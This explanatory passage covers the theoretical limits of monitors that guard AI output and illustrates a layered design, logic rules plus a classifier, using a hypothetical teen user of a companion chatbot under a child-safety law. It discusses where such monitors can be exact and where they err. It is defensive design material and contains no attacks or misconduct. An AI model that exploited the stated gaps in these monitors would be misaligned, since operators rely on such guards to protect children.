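An algorithm can always check whether a text contains a banned phrase, but none can always tell whether a computer program would ever delete a file. The program may run a calculation before it deletes anything, and no algorithm can always tell whether that calculation will end. The operating system can still act as a monitor and block the deletion when the program attempts it. Amer and colleagues show that such a monitor can be perfect if someone has named the forbidden actions and the monitor can observe and stop each one.

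The theorem applies less to ordinary chatbots than its title may suggest. Real replies have a maximum length, so there are finitely many possible replies, and a perfect guard could in principle be an enormous table of forbidden texts. The theorem also sets no minimum average error rate, so a guard that is wrong about infinitely many texts could still rarely make mistakes if those texts hardly ever occur.

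The theorem assumes that the set of forbidden texts is known, but for most laws on speech it is hard to decide which texts belong in that set. For example, three legal experts could not agree which of 100 tweets were prosecutable in Greece. Amer and colleagues recommend that a rule defined by meaning should state the error rate it tolerates for a particular use and kind of attacker.

A rulebase is still subject to these limits because it relies on a tagger to interpret the message. Rules like those in the five-line program, with a fixed list of tags and places, always finish and always give the same answer for the same input, so they can enforce a policy about tags perfectly. But the law is about what the message says, and the tagger decides whether the message denies the Holocaust before the rules are applied.

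### Three duties of one chatbot

The companion chatbot that fifteen-year-old Maya uses shows how an operator could divide the work. Suppose her chat again begins at 4 pm on 1 August 2027, when the limits in Adam's Law apply.

#### The session limit: rules

Nothing in the one-hour limit on a child's session depends on what anyone writes, so a language model could only add errors:

```
session_over(U, Now) :- protected(U), session_start(U, T),
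                        limit(U, L), Now - T >= L.
```

Here, `protected(U)` is true for every user the operator treats as a child, and L is the limit in minutes. At 5 pm the rule succeeds and the app ends the session. Ending a session is also a named action under the operator's control, so enforcement can be exact. The remaining risk is that a fact is wrong, such as the user's age.

#### Suicidal thoughts: a classifier

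A user who writes "Nobody would notice if I wasn't here" may need a crisis referral or may be talking about a party. The sentence contains no obvious keyword, so the decision depends entirely on how its language is interpreted. A classifier trained on such messages can process the sentence together with the earlier conversation.

The operator can then choose how cautious to be by setting a threshold. If the classifier gives the message a probability of 0.3, Maya would get a referral at a threshold of 0.2 but not at 0.5. A lower threshold makes sense here because an unnecessary referral does much less harm than a missed one. Location and age rules would add little, since an operator would hardly want to withhold a crisis number from an adult or from someone in another state.

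#### Romantic replies: both

At 4:40 pm, the chatbot drafts, "I love you too." This draft is a problem under Adam's Law only if the reader is a child. The rules therefore determine whether the question of romance matters, and a classifier answers it:

```
ask(M, U, romantic) :- draft(M, U), location(U, california),
                       protected(U), today(D),
                       applies_on(adam_children, D).
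block(M, U)         :- ask(M, U, romantic), answer(M, romantic, yes).
```

For Maya, all the conditions of `ask` hold, so the layer sends the draft and the recent conversation to the classifier with the question "Does the reply express romantic interest in the user?" If the answer is yes, the second rule blocks the draft. For Ben, a verified adult in the same city, `protected` fails, so the layer never calls the classifier. If several laws apply to Maya, the rules can select the questions for all of them, and VFM can answer those questions together.

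If the draft reaches Maya anyway, the operator can tell from the log which part to repair. If the question is missing from the log, the rules used a wrong age, place or date. If the question is there and the classifier's answer was no, the classifier misclassified the reply, and the operator needs a better question or more training examples.
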